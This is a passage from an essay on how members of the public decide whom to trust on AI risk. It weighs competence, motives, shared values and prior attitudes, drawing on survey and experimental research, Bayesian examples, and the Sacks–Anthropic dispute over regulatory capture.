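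This is the most direct evidence against the competence view on AI, though it has limits. Groups of 430 are too small to reveal a slight advantage for scientists. Readers could also have assumed that a journalist got the figure about Ireland from a scientist, so that both texts rested on the same expertise. Most importantly, nobody contradicted the claim. Brodeur's respondents only had to decide whether one plausible source was good enough, while a voter who hears from both Hinton and LeCun has to choose between them. People may need a source to be competent enough to take seriously, but give little credit for expertise beyond that. That would also fit the Yale results, where the source's name mattered a great deal and the distrusted sources included *Pravda*, which almost nobody thought trustworthy.

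General respect for science does go along with support for AI. Eom and colleagues, who work at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, surveyed 2,519 US adults between October 7 and 16, 2025. They sorted respondents by how much authority they give to science, which combines trust in science as a source of knowledge, deference to scientists in public decisions, and confidence that science and technology benefit society. Support for AI research was 50% in the lowest group, 59% in the middle and 75% in the highest. For federal funding of that research, the figures were 32%, 45% and 62%. (The report's tables of support for AI research by party, age, gender, education and income repeat the figures for federal funding, so they can't show how those groups differ on research itself.)

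These are correlations, and part of the connection comes from how respect for science is defined. Someone who believes that technology benefits society will probably support research into a new technology, whatever they think of scientists' knowledge. People who respected science more were also only slightly less worried about AI. In the group that gave science the most authority, 48% thought AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 53% in the group that gave it the least. The groups differed more on benefits, which 37% of the highest group and 18% of the lowest rated as large. The most pro-science Americans therefore seem to support AI research because they expect greater benefits from AI, though they worry about it nearly as much as everyone else.

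### Whether scientists lose credibility by taking sides

Scientists who warn about AI often call for particular rules, as Hinton and Bengio did in their open letter in October. If people trust scientists for their knowledge, scientists who campaign might look like just another interest group. Researchers have mostly studied this worry in climate science.

In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University had more than 1,200 Americans read a short biography and one Facebook post by an invented climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson. The posts represented six levels of advocacy, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*. One of the researchers wrote in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public’s trust* that they found at least some tolerance for advocacy. The type of policy seems to have mattered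 more than the level of advocacy. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, notes that scientists can back widely accepted measures such as cutting carbon dioxide without losing credibility, but that calling for nuclear power plants is riskier.

*Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that Simon Donner, a climate scientist, welcomed the findings but warned in a commentary that scientists should not take them as a "green light" to say anything without considering the repercussions. His caution seems justified, because Wilson's readers saw a single post and no reply. Real scientists who campaign attract opponents, and a voter may hear a remark like LeCun's about agendas soon after hearing a scientist's warning.

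Scientists can also lose credibility without advocating anything. In *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, Vraga, Myers and colleagues (2018) showed 808 Americans a newspaper opinion piece in which Wilson only described a risk. He was less credible when he warned about marijuana than about flu or severe weather, and less credible on climate change than on flu. The differences were at most about half a point on a roughly eight-point scale. The marijuana warning made him look more conservative, which helped him with conservatives and hurt him with liberals. A scientist who avoids policy to protect a reputation for neutrality may still lose some of it by choosing a divisive subject.

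Many people say they want scientists to speak up, while others find any closeness to politics suspicious. In a 2021 survey of about 900 Americans and Germans, most respondents in both countries wanted climate scientists to be more politically engaged than they were, according to a co-author writing in Scientific American. *They never appear on TV* reports that when Germans and South Africans were asked what makes a publicly visible scientist trustworthy, several said that such scientists push the government's agenda.

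None of these experiments was about AI, which in early 2025 was much less divisive than climate change. Liberals and conservatives differed by 0.28 points on Walter and colleagues' five-point overall rating of AI scientists, compared with 1.32 points for climate scientists in 2023. If AI is still closer to flu than to climate change in how divisive it is, a scientist who supports independent safety standards, which most Americans favor, would probably lose little trust. Calling for a less popular policy could lose them more, as it seems to for climate scientists who recommend nuclear power.

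## The view that people look at motives

The competence view does not easily explain why people trust university researchers over the companies that build AI. On the motives view, people do so because they first ask what a speaker stands to gain. A company that sells AI has reason to call it safe or powerful, whatever its engineers know, while a professor usually has less at stake.

Asking about motives is sensible for someone who cannot check the claim itself, and most people have practice at it from dealing with salespeople. It can also lead to good decisions. *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia 2004) describes an exit poll that the political scientist Arthur Lupia ran in California in 1988, when voters faced five rival ballot measures on insurance after campaigns that cost over $80 million. Voters who knew little about the measures but knew which ones the insurance industry backed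 could be wary of those, and they voted much like voters who knew a lot.

### Speaking against interest

If people discount claims that serve the speaker, they should give extra weight to claims that cost the speaker something. *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, 1966) tested this. Participants read an interview in which a habitual criminal argued for either stricter or more lenient courts. Others read the same arguments from a respected public official. When the criminal asked for leniency, he persuaded nobody, and opinion shifted slightly the other way. When he asked for stricter courts, which would have hurt him, he was about as persuasive as the official. Textbooks still cite the study to show that people trust those who have nothing to gain, as a chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly does.

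Lyons, Hasell and colleagues review similar findings in *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*. Politicians who say things that damage their own party seem more credible, often even to people who don't share their politics. In a study of messages against alcohol, audiences thought better of a reformed alcoholic than of a lifelong teetotaler.

*Causal Inferences about Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (Eagly, Wood and Chaiken, 1978) separates two suspicions a listener might have about a speaker. He may not know the truth, perhaps because he has spent his career hearing one side, or he may know it but be unwilling to say it because his audience or employer would object. Students read a politician's speech attacking a company for polluting a river. Some learned that he had a record of supporting environmentalists or was speaking to a group of them. Others learned that he had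 ties to business or was speaking to the company's supporters. The speech was more persuasive when it went against what students would expect from his background or audience. Students also thought him less sincere when he told an audience what it wanted to hear.

Both suspicions arise about AI. One is that an executive knows about a danger but keeps quiet to protect sales. The other is that people believe what they say but have mostly heard one side, and LeCun's complaint that people in AI safety have an agenda is closer to this second suspicion.

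People who suspect a source of bias sometimes correct for it instead of ignoring the source. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) asked people to value imaginary used cars after hearing estimates from friends of the buyer, friends of the seller and neutral parties, who varied in how much they knew about cars. The results fit a model in which people correct an estimate for the source's loyalty and then give the corrected figure more weight if the source is an expert. A source's loyalty therefore mattered more when the source was an expert. If people judge AI companies in the same way, the companies' motives will matter more to those who think the companies know more.

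### When it is reasonable to believe a stranger

Lupia and Mathew McCubbins used game theory in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998) to work out when a listener can reasonably believe someone she does not know. In their model, a speaker tells her that one option is better or worse than another, and he may be lying. She does not know whether he knows anything relevant or whether he would benefit from the choice that is best for her.

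Suppose the speaker does know whether a danger is real, and let $c$ be the chance that he shares the listener's interests. If he shares them, he tells the truth. If his interests conflict with hers, he lies. He therefore warns her with probability $c$ when the danger is real and with probability $1-c$ when it is not, which gives his warning this weight:

$$\frac{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{danger})}{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{no danger})} = \frac{c}{1-c}$$

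If there is a 75% chance that a speaker shares a listener's interests, his warning is three times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't. If the chance is 50%, the warning is equally likely either way, and she learns nothing from it. Below 50%, she might try assuming the opposite of whatever he says, but a speaker who expected that would reverse his message. So without outside help, she should believe him only if she thinks he may know something and more likely than not shares her interests.

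Lupia and McCubbins identified three outside forces that can make up for doubts about a speaker's interests:

- A penalty for lying can cost a dishonest speaker more than the lie would gain him.
- A chance that somebody will check the claim makes a lie less useful.
- A visible cost of speaking shows that the speaker thinks the matter is worth paying for.

The last of these is the weakest evidence of honesty, because people also spend money to mislead. The groups that spent over $80 million on California's insurance measures clearly cared about the result, but their advertisements were not necessarily true.

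Lupia and McCubbins tested the model with a game in which participants earned a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. Another participant advised them to say heads or tails. Hidden rolls of a die determined whether the adviser knew the answer and whether the adviser earned money when the participant guessed right or when the participant guessed wrong. The results supported the model's prediction that people would follow advice, and benefit from it, when advisers faced a large enough penalty for lying or a high enough chance of having their advice checked.

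They also ran a telephone survey experiment with 1,464 people, asking whether spending money on more prisons was a good idea. One fifth heard no endorsement. The others heard that either Rush Limbaugh, a conservative talk show host, or Phil Donahue, a liberal one, supported or opposed the spending. Lupia concluded that what mattered most was whether people thought the host knew about the issue and usually agreed with him, and that a shared ideology had its effect by shaping these perceptions. This supports the model, but usually agreeing with someone is only a loose sign of shared interests and could equally be a sign of shared values.

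### What a warning is worth

In a hypothetical example, a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger from AI is real. A scientist with no stake in the matter would warn about it 60% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not. In 1,000 such situations, the danger would be real in 100, and the scientist would warn in 60 of them. The scientist would also warn in 180 of the 900 where it was not real. So 60 of the 240 warnings would be correct, and hearing one should raise the listener's estimate to 25%.

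Suppose the warning comes from the head of an AI company, and the listener thinks that warnings help him because they make his product sound powerful and may lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. She assumes he would certainly give the warning if the danger were real, but would also give it 80% of the time if it were not. The warning is then only 1.25 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Of every 820 such warnings, 100 would be correct, so her estimate should rise only from 10% to about 12%. He may know more than the scientist and be entirely sincere, but she learns little from the warning because he would probably have given it anyway.

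If she thought instead that warnings hurt him by frightening customers and investors, she might assume that he would warn 30% of the time if the danger were real and only 3% of the time if it were not. A warning would then be correct in 30 of 57 cases, so her estimate should rise to about 53%. The same warning from the same person could therefore be weak or strong evidence, depending on what she thinks he gains or loses by giving it.

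Real listeners are not this exact. *Learning Together Slowly* (Hill 2017) found, in an experiment on political facts, that people changed their beliefs about 73% as much as probability theory requires. They came closer to that standard when the information fit what they already believed. Someone who doubts that AI is dangerous would therefore probably stop short of 25% after the scientist's warning.

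Speakers may also adapt to suspicious listeners. The economists Chung and Harbaugh studied experts who may gain from the choices they recommend. When listeners are unsure whether an expert is biased, an unbiased one may recommend the opposite of what a biased one would, to seem independent. An unbiased AI researcher who doesn't want to sound like a salesman might then exaggerate the danger, which would mislead listeners who believe any statement that goes against the speaker's interest.

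### What people think the companies want

It matters, then, whether the public thinks AI companies gain or lose by warning about AI. Polls have mostly asked instead why the companies promote AI. In May 2026, CBS News and YouGov asked 2,064 US adults why AI companies encourage people to use AI (CBS News, 2026). Large majorities thought the companies wanted more power and wanted to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought they wanted to make scientific and medical advances and to simplify everyday tasks. Many people must therefore have thought the companies had both selfish and generous motives.

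These answers do not show how people would interpret a warning from an AI executive. Someone who thinks the companies want power might see the warning as a rare moment of honesty, because it could put off customers, or as another attempt to gain power, this time over the rules.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. The survey came from the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI risk. Only 31% of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity. People with lower incomes were considerably more worried about its effects than respondents in general. This fits the motives view if people ask whether they will share in the companies' gains, though richer people may also be more optimistic for other reasons,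 such as secure jobs.

### Anthropic and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's warnings about AI have brought this suspicion into national politics. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder who ran the company's policy work, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and said he was "deeply afraid", partly because AI systems were beginning to help build their successors. He also said he was optimistic that people could make AI work for them.

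David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, responded on October 14. He accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture happens when a regulated industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Sacks thinks Anthropic frightens the government into passing strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, and that these rules then drive out startups and freely available open-source models (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*).

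According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, Sacks also accused Anthropic of trying to "backdoor Woke AI" and other regulations through Democratic states such as California. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports Sacks's argument that a patchwork of state laws could cost the United States its lead over China. Sacks denied targeting Anthropic, noting that the White House had approved its Claude app for government use. In his view, the company had chosen to present itself as the administration's foe.

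Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week after Sacks's post, Anthropic's chief executive gave a longer answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He said the company would prefer one national standard to a patchwork of state laws but could not wait for Congress. It had therefore supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had backed this exemption and proposed an early form of it. Amodei added that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also said Anthropic had given up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese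 control.

The exemption is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 was meant to crush startups, but a weaker answer to the general charge of capture, because a company that already publishes its safety protocols loses little when the law makes its large rivals do the same. Anthropic's part in drafting the exemption could mean that it was concerned for small companies or that it was helping to write its own rules.

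Speaking out hurt Anthropic's relations with the White House, and by December Amodei was meeting officials in Washington to repair them (Jones 2025, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*). But it is hard to tell how much the company lost overall. According to 404 Media, many of the industry's fiercest critics think such warnings make AI companies look more valuable and powerful. By August 2026, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly running at $65 billion a year.

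Nearly everyone in the dispute had something to gain. 404 Media thought the capture charge would have been more compelling from someone other than Sacks and his ally Elon Musk, who could shape AI policy to favor their own companies and investments. Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", is a partner at a firm that had invested in it. A voter who wants a speaker with nothing to gain would trust almost nobody in this dispute, and would probably also want to know who funds the campaign groups on each side.

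Even if Sacks is right about Anthropic's strategy, that is not evidence that AI is safe. In the invented example, a warning that would come regardless of the facts leaves the listener's estimate at 10%, and she would need other evidence to lower it.

The argument resumed in August 2026 on a podcast co-hosted by Sacks, who had by then left his White House post. The investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI, and Sacks repeated the capture charge. Amodei responded on X that Anthropic tries to propose rules that burden the leading companies more than their smaller competitors. He called the public's dislike of AI "a crisis of trust", said he did not think warnings were its main cause, and added that the companies had yet to deliver the benefits they promised. In the exchange that followed, Sacks wrote that a regulatory agency for AI would amount to "a DMV for AI", referring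 to the state offices where Americans wait in line for driver's licenses. He argued that American AI models would have to wait for approval while Chinese models would not.

Lupia and McCubbins's conditions suggest that company warnings would be more believable if outsiders could check them. Clark urged the public to force AI companies to share economic data, monitor for harm to children and publish details about AI systems that don't behave as intended. Rules like these would let outsiders check some of what the companies say. They would help less with claims about what future systems might do, because there would be nothing to check yet.

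### Researchers who leave in order to speak

A researcher who quits an AI company to warn about it has apparently made a sacrifice that an executive has not. Hinton's departure from Google is the best-known example. Leaving also reduces one of the two suspicions that Eagly and colleagues studied, since a former employee no longer has to please the employer. It doesn't reduce the other, because someone who has spent years among people worried about AI may have heard mostly their side.

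An experiment on leadership suggests that visible sacrifices build trust. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber set up joint ventures in which a leader knew more than the followers about likely returns and often had more to gain if everyone invested. Followers were more likely to take later advice from leaders who had sometimes passed up potentially profitable chances to recommend investing. These followers could learn from repeated decisions, but a researcher can usually resign in protest only once.

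Resigning is not always a sacrifice. Ingram (2025), in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, notes that Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. They now run one of OpenAI's main competitors. To judge how much someone sacrificed by leaving, a listener would have to know what they gave up and where they went next.

### A test of changing sides

The best direct test of the motives view concerns genetically modified (GM) crops. Mark Lynas, an environmental writer, helped lead the campaign against them before he changed his mind. In spring 2017, Lyons and colleagues showed each of 727 US adults one of three videos from a talk he gave in 2013. In the first, which lasted 90 seconds, he described the benefits of the crops. In the second, which was about as long, he also listed his old beliefs and called them myths. The third lasted over three minutes and included his account of changing his mind after realizing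 that he accepted the science on climate change but rejected it on GM crops.

The videos about his conversion did not make Lynas seem more credible, as they should have if people trust speakers more when honesty hurts them. On a seven-point scale of credibility, the short conversion video scored 0.02 points higher than the plain one and the long video 0.13 points higher, and either difference could be chance. Viewers' impressions of why he held his view, such as whether other people had manipulated him, did not explain the effect on attitudes either. Both conversion videos did make his arguments seem stronger, by about 0.28 points, and people who found the arguments stronger were more favorable to GM crops. The full story of his conversion made no further difference, even though it more than doubled the length of the video.

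The second half of this finding is less certain than the first. Lyons and colleagues assigned the videos at random, so the videos probably did cause the difference in how strong the arguments seemed. But they did not assign people's opinions of the arguments, and they measured those opinions after asking about GM crops. Some viewers may have called the arguments strong because they already liked the crops. One question asked whether an argument had made them feel confident about GM crops, which is nearly the same as asking about their attitude toward them.

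The experiment may also have missed a real gain in credibility. Of those who saw the plain video, 54% already thought that Lynas had changed his mind, perhaps because its title card said he had written books on climate change. So if viewers gave him credit for converting, many in the comparison group did too. Lynas also had less distrust to overcome than the criminal in the 1966 experiment, whose argument for leniency had persuaded nobody. An AI executive's position is closer to the criminal's, because much of the public distrusts AI executives from the start.

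Few viewers could have known what Lynas had given up by changing sides, since only 8% said they knew a lot about genetic modification. They heard about his reasons, which may be why they paid attention to his arguments. To find out whether sacrifice itself builds trust, researchers could give all participants the same warning about AI but tell only some that the speaker had given up valuable company shares to make it.

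## The view that people look for shared values

Almost every source on AI has something to gain. On the shared-values view, people can still trust a source that has the same goals as they do. A parent worried about chatbots and children may trust a campaign group that raises money on that worry. Someone who wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones may trust an executive who says the same, even though he owns shares in his company.

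Trusting people who share one's values is sensible because many questions about AI policy are not purely technical. Two researchers might agree that independent safety tests would delay new medical AI by a year and slightly lower the chance of a serious accident, but disagree about whether the delay is worth it. A voter who can't check their science can still favor the one who weighs speed against safety as she does. That researcher's advice is closer to what she would conclude if she knew as much. A better-informed researcher with other priorities might lead her to support a rule she would dislike. The view also fits the low scores Americans give AI scientists for sharing their values.

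### Value similarity

Value similarity is the impression that a source shares one's goals and priorities on the issue in question. The psychologists Earle and Cvetkovich built a theory of trust on it in the 1990s. They argued against the traditional account, in which people trust an institution once they have evidence that it is competent and responsible. They thought trust mainly serves to simplify a complicated world, and collecting evidence about institutions makes it more complicated. A voter with the time and skill to assess a nuclear regulator's record would have much less need to trust it.

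In *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000) tested the theory on students at the University of Zürich. They proposed that value similarity leads to trust, and that trust in the people responsible for a technology makes its benefits look larger and its risks smaller. Researchers usually measure value similarity by asking respondents how strongly they agree or disagree that an organization shares their values, opinions and goals, thinks like them, and acts as they would.

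This model fit the students' views of pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener very well. It also helped explain why people who think a technology is dangerous tend to think it is not very useful, although plenty of dangerous things are useful. When Siegrist and colleagues held trust constant, the link between perceived risk and perceived benefit weakened. Apparently, students who trusted the people in charge of a technology saw more good and less harm in it.

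This evidence is limited because it consists of correlations between answers that are close in meaning. Someone who agrees that a regulator "acts as I would" has nearly said that she trusts it, and people may also assume that an organization they already trust shares their values. In *Trust and Risk Perception*, a review of the research, Siegrist (2021) concedes that most studies are surveys that reveal little about causes, and concludes that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the people asked. Trust accounts for up to 70% of the variation in how risky people think something is in some studies, and for 5% to 20% in others.

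### Judging the expert by the conclusion

Scientists rarely state their values, but listeners may infer them from their conclusions. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010) investigated whether such inferences affect whom people consider an expert. They use the term "cultural cognition" for the tendency to form beliefs about risk that suit one's values.

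The study's sample was about 1,500 US adults, classified by worldview. Hierarchical individualists accept differences in rank and think people should look after themselves. Egalitarian communitarians want more equality and more collective responsibility. Respondents imagined that a friend was making up his mind about an issue and planned to read a book by a particular scientist, who was fictional. They saw the scientist's photograph, his impressive academic record and an extract from the book, then said how far they agreed that he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. His record stayed the same, but the extract was chosen at random to present the danger from the issue as either serious or slight.

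When a scientist wrote that climate change was an established danger, hierarchical individualists were over 70 percentage points less likely than egalitarian communitarians to consider him an expert. When he wrote that the evidence was unsettled, egalitarian communitarians were over 50 points less likely than hierarchical individualists to consider him one. The same pattern appeared when another scientist wrote about burying nuclear waste deep underground. Hierarchical individualists more readily accepted him as an expert if he called it safe, and egalitarian communitarians if he called it dangerous. The US National Academy of Sciences agreed with the egalitarian communitarians on climate change but had concluded that deep burial was safe, so neither group was simply accepting the scientists who agreed with the Academy.

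If people judge experts by shared values, counting experts is even less useful than Goldman feared, because each side will leave out the other side's scientists and sincerely report that most experts agree with it. Kahan and colleagues found that people with different worldviews disagreed about what most scientists believed.

One criticism is that marking down a scientist for his conclusion can be good reasoning. Suppose a listener is 90% sure that burying nuclear waste is safe. She thinks that half of the people with impressive records are reliable experts, who are right 90% of the time, and that the other half do no better than a coin toss. A reliable expert would call burial dangerous if it were dangerous and he was right (0.1 × 0.9) or if it were safe and he was wrong (0.9 × 0.1), which adds up to 18%. An unreliable one would do so 50% of the time. So if she hears that burial is dangerous,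 the chance that the speaker is reliable is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.18}{0.5 \times 0.18 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.26$$

If he had called burial safe, the same calculation would give 62%. The listener rates the same record at 62% or 26% depending on the conclusion, without any bias. Someone who started out 90% sure that burial is dangerous would give the opposite ratings. The philosopher Neil Levy notes that several formal studies support this kind of reasoning. The experiment therefore cannot show whether respondents reacted to the scientist's apparent values or just thought he was wrong. But if respondents got their existing opinions by listening to people who shared their values, then values still matter indirectly.

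The question about expertise also combined knowledge and trustworthiness, so respondents who thought the scientist was knowledgeable but not trustworthy had no way to say so. The answers could reflect doubts about his honesty more than his knowledge.

Worldviews also don't explain why some subjects divide people and others don't. Conservation was long a strong current in American conservatism, and environmental policy became partisan only later. The psychologist Sander van der Linden has argued that cultural cognition is more an explanation of why political opponents disagree about a few contested subjects than a theory of culture or thinking. Some of the disagreement may also come from ignorance, since people who doubt climate change greatly underestimate how many scientists accept it.

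### Whether it is reasonable to trust one's own side

Levy (2017), in *Due deference to denialism*, argues that people who reject established science often think in the same way as people who accept it. Ignorance and poor reasoning explain little of the difference. Among American conservatives, those who know more science and reason more reflectively are more likely to reject the consensus on climate change. Nearly everyone relies on others for such beliefs, and Levy thinks people filter their sources for competence and benevolence, which protects them from fools and from those who would exploit them. Even young children prefer informants who seem both knowledgeable and kind.

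On this view, shared politics or religion is a reasonable sign of benevolence, because someone who shares my values will tend to promote what I care about. This method can mislead people when a factual claim becomes associated with one political side. Once the left is known for accepting climate science, conservatives tend to see a scientist who accepts it as a political opponent, and his qualifications no longer help. Liberals also judge people by shared values, but they end up trusting people who trust the real experts. Levy calls them "epistemically luckier" rather than more rational, and adds that they could lose their trust in science through a similar process.

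The same thing could happen with AI. David Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture and of promoting "Woke AI". A conservative who believes the accusation of capture has a reason to discount Anthropic's warnings, but could still accept the same warnings from a professor. If she comes to think that worrying about AI is a left-wing position, she may discount the professor too.

Simpson and Handfield (2025), in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, make the best case against Levy. They accept that improving the information people receive will usually do more good than teaching them to think critically. But they criticize his 2022 book *Bad Beliefs*, which goes further than the earlier article and defends relatively unquestioning deference to the recognized authorities in one's own group. Drawing on a point by the philosopher Alex Worsnip, they argue that people who believe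 the earth is a few thousand years old know that many others disagree, so Levy has to explain why it is rational for them to give their own side's word so much more weight.

Simpson and Handfield imagine a cult leader who predicts that the world will end on a certain date. When the date passes, the leader says the world will end twelve months later. A follower may be unable to check the leader's astronomy, and the leader still has all the outward signs of authority. But the follower can see that something is wrong, and ought to stop deferring. People who aren't experts make judgments like this fairly often, and Simpson and Handfield think a society needs them to, because somebody has to notice when its trusted sources are unreliable.

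I side with the objection as far as the book is concerned, though it does less damage to Levy's article.

 

The people in the article check their sources for signs of knowledge as well as goodwill. But shared values are evidence that a speaker won't deceive a listener, not that he knows anything about nuclear waste or AI. Two speakers who share a listener's goals may still differ greatly in how often they are right, and she can notice when a speaker's explanations keep changing.

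Wanting to belong can also affect what people accept. *Believing to belong*, a direct reply to Levy, argues that people sometimes accept discredited theories because doing so helps them coordinate with others who hold similar beliefs. If so, better evidence about who is reliable would not be enough to change their minds, because they could lose friends by giving up the belief.

### Party cues on AI

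A party cue is knowledge of where a party or its leader stands, used as a guide to one's own view. It lets people find a source with similar values with very little effort, and it can influence them more than the content of a proposal. Levy cites an experiment in which liberals and conservatives judged welfare policies much more by which party supposedly supported them than by what the policies would do. In another, Israelis and Palestinians rated a peace proposal differently depending on which side's negotiators they thought had written it.

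Americans had few clear cues from the parties on AI until recently, and in early 2025 liberals and conservatives gave AI scientists almost the same ratings. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that the order clarified where the parties stand. But Congress had almost unanimously defeated an earlier attempt to stop states from regulating AI, so Republican voters had received conflicting cues from their own party.

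Trust has since become more partisan. The table shows Pew Research Center's figures for the share of each party, including independents who lean toward it, that has little or no confidence in the government or in companies.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
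| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Distrust of companies did not change in the public as a whole, but the parties moved in opposite directions. Views of the government changed more. Democrats used to be more confident in it than Republicans by 16 points and are now less confident by 13. The White House changed hands in between. It is hard to see why Democrats and Republicans would reach opposite conclusions about whether the government had become more competent, so they probably judged it by whether the people running it were on their side. Still, most Republicans lack confidence in a government that their own party runs, so party loyalty explains only part of their views.

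Company reputations have also become more partisan. Axios (2026) reported that in the May results of its annual poll with Harris on well-known brands, OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, compared with one point in 2024. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. President Trump's support for the industry may have reassured Republicans, but age may explain part of the shift. Younger voters lean Democratic, and 42% of the youngest adults in the poll thought AI would harm jobs and wages for people like them.

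Anthropic doesn't fit the pattern. It had angered the administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its AI for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which should have been a strong cue for Republicans to distrust it. Yet Republicans and Democrats scored it only a point apart, and it ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Republicans may have noticed the dispute and not minded, but it is at least as likely that many never heard of it, since few Americans had an opinion of Anthropic in other polling that spring.

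### Whom to trust and what to do

Democrats and Republicans disagree less about whether to regulate AI than about who should be in charge. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 US citizens conducted between February 17 and March 20, 2026. Sixty-five percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans. So a majority of Republicans wanted more regulation a few months after the president had moved against state rules. They could support both that move and more regulation by preferring federal rules, and 52% of all respondents wanted the federal government to take the lead.

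The same survey asked whether Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024, would have done a better job than he had on eight issues. On regulating AI, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. This 65-point gap was large, but it was the smallest of the eight; the gap on the economy was 76 points. AI also had the highest share of people who thought the two would have done about the same, at 24%. Many Americans evidently have no strong idea of what either party would do about AI, but most of those with one favor their own side.

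The parties do not agree completely about policy. The 24-point gap between them on whether the government has done too little is larger than their 12-point gap in distrust of companies. Part of the larger gap may come from the question, since saying in early 2026 that "the government" has done too little is also a criticism of a Republican administration. The Quinnipiac question about independent safety standards, which drew far more support, did not mention anyone's record. Agreement seems to be widest when a question names no one who would get the credit or the blame. Sanders and Schneier also point to agreement in some local disputes, where both progressives and Trump supporters have turned out against data centers in states such as Maryland, Arizona and Michigan.

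General support for regulation can hide disagreement about what it should do. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026), an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, describes a study by Borwein, Magistro, Alvarez and two colleagues, published in *Public Opinion Quarterly*. An earlier version circulated as *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*. The researchers asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians who would gain and who would lose from AI, for example whether it would lower prices and whether it would help workers or replace them. Using latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers, they identified four groups.

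A large group saw AI as a threat that would harm consumers and replace workers. They preferred policies that delay job losses, while more optimistic people favored helping workers adapt, for instance through retraining. These beliefs also divided voters along existing party lines. Asking whether AI needs more regulation would not reveal this disagreement about what should be done.

The "looming partisan battle" in Dolan's headline is a forecast. Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily exploit these divisions, but their survey recorded beliefs at only one time, so it doesn't show what happens when politicians try. Dolan also writes that voters tend to adopt their chosen leaders' views on such issues. The survey can't establish that either, because people who expect AI to take jobs may have chosen their party for related reasons, such as its position on unions.

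An experiment could separate these possibilities, and the economist Siyu Wang registered one on a related question in August 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026) describes a plan to ask 600 to 800 participants what they expect AI to do. A computer then assigns each of them to reflect on belonging to an economic group, on belonging to a cultural group, or on neither. Afterwards they divide $100 among four organizations that deal with different effects of AI, and say how much they support policies on inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination. The study was due to end on November 1, and its registry entry, last updated in September, lists no results.

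If people who have just thought about their economic position give more to one cause and people who have just thought about their culture give more to another, that would suggest that part of the division over AI depends on which identity politicians bring to mind. But the experiment does not vary party cues or who makes a claim, so it cannot show whether voters would change their minds about a rule because their party's leader opposed it. It is also fairly small, with 600 participants, and Wang calculates that it can reliably detect a difference between two identity groups' responses only if that difference is at least about 0.56 standard deviations. If support for a policy had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, reflecting on identity would have to move one group at least 14 points further than the other. Persuasion effects in survey experiments are often much smaller,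 so finding no difference would not rule out a politically important one.

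## The view that people trust whoever confirms what they already feel

On the fourth view, people mostly start with a feeling about AI and trust whoever confirms it, rather than choosing sources for their competence, motives or values and then forming opinions from them. Someone uneasy about AI finds Hinton wise and honest, while someone who enjoys using it thinks the same of LeCun. Each can give good reasons for the choice, such as a Turing Award or a shared concern for ordinary people, but would probably have found reasons to trust whichever man agreed with them. Kahan's readers judged the same academic record differently depending on the scientist's conclusion, which fits this view as well as the shared-values view.

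On this view, whom people trust depends mainly on their prior attitude, meaning how favorably they feel about a technology before hearing a source. If that is right, a campaign that recruits better messengers will mostly please people who already agree with it.

### One feeling behind several judgments

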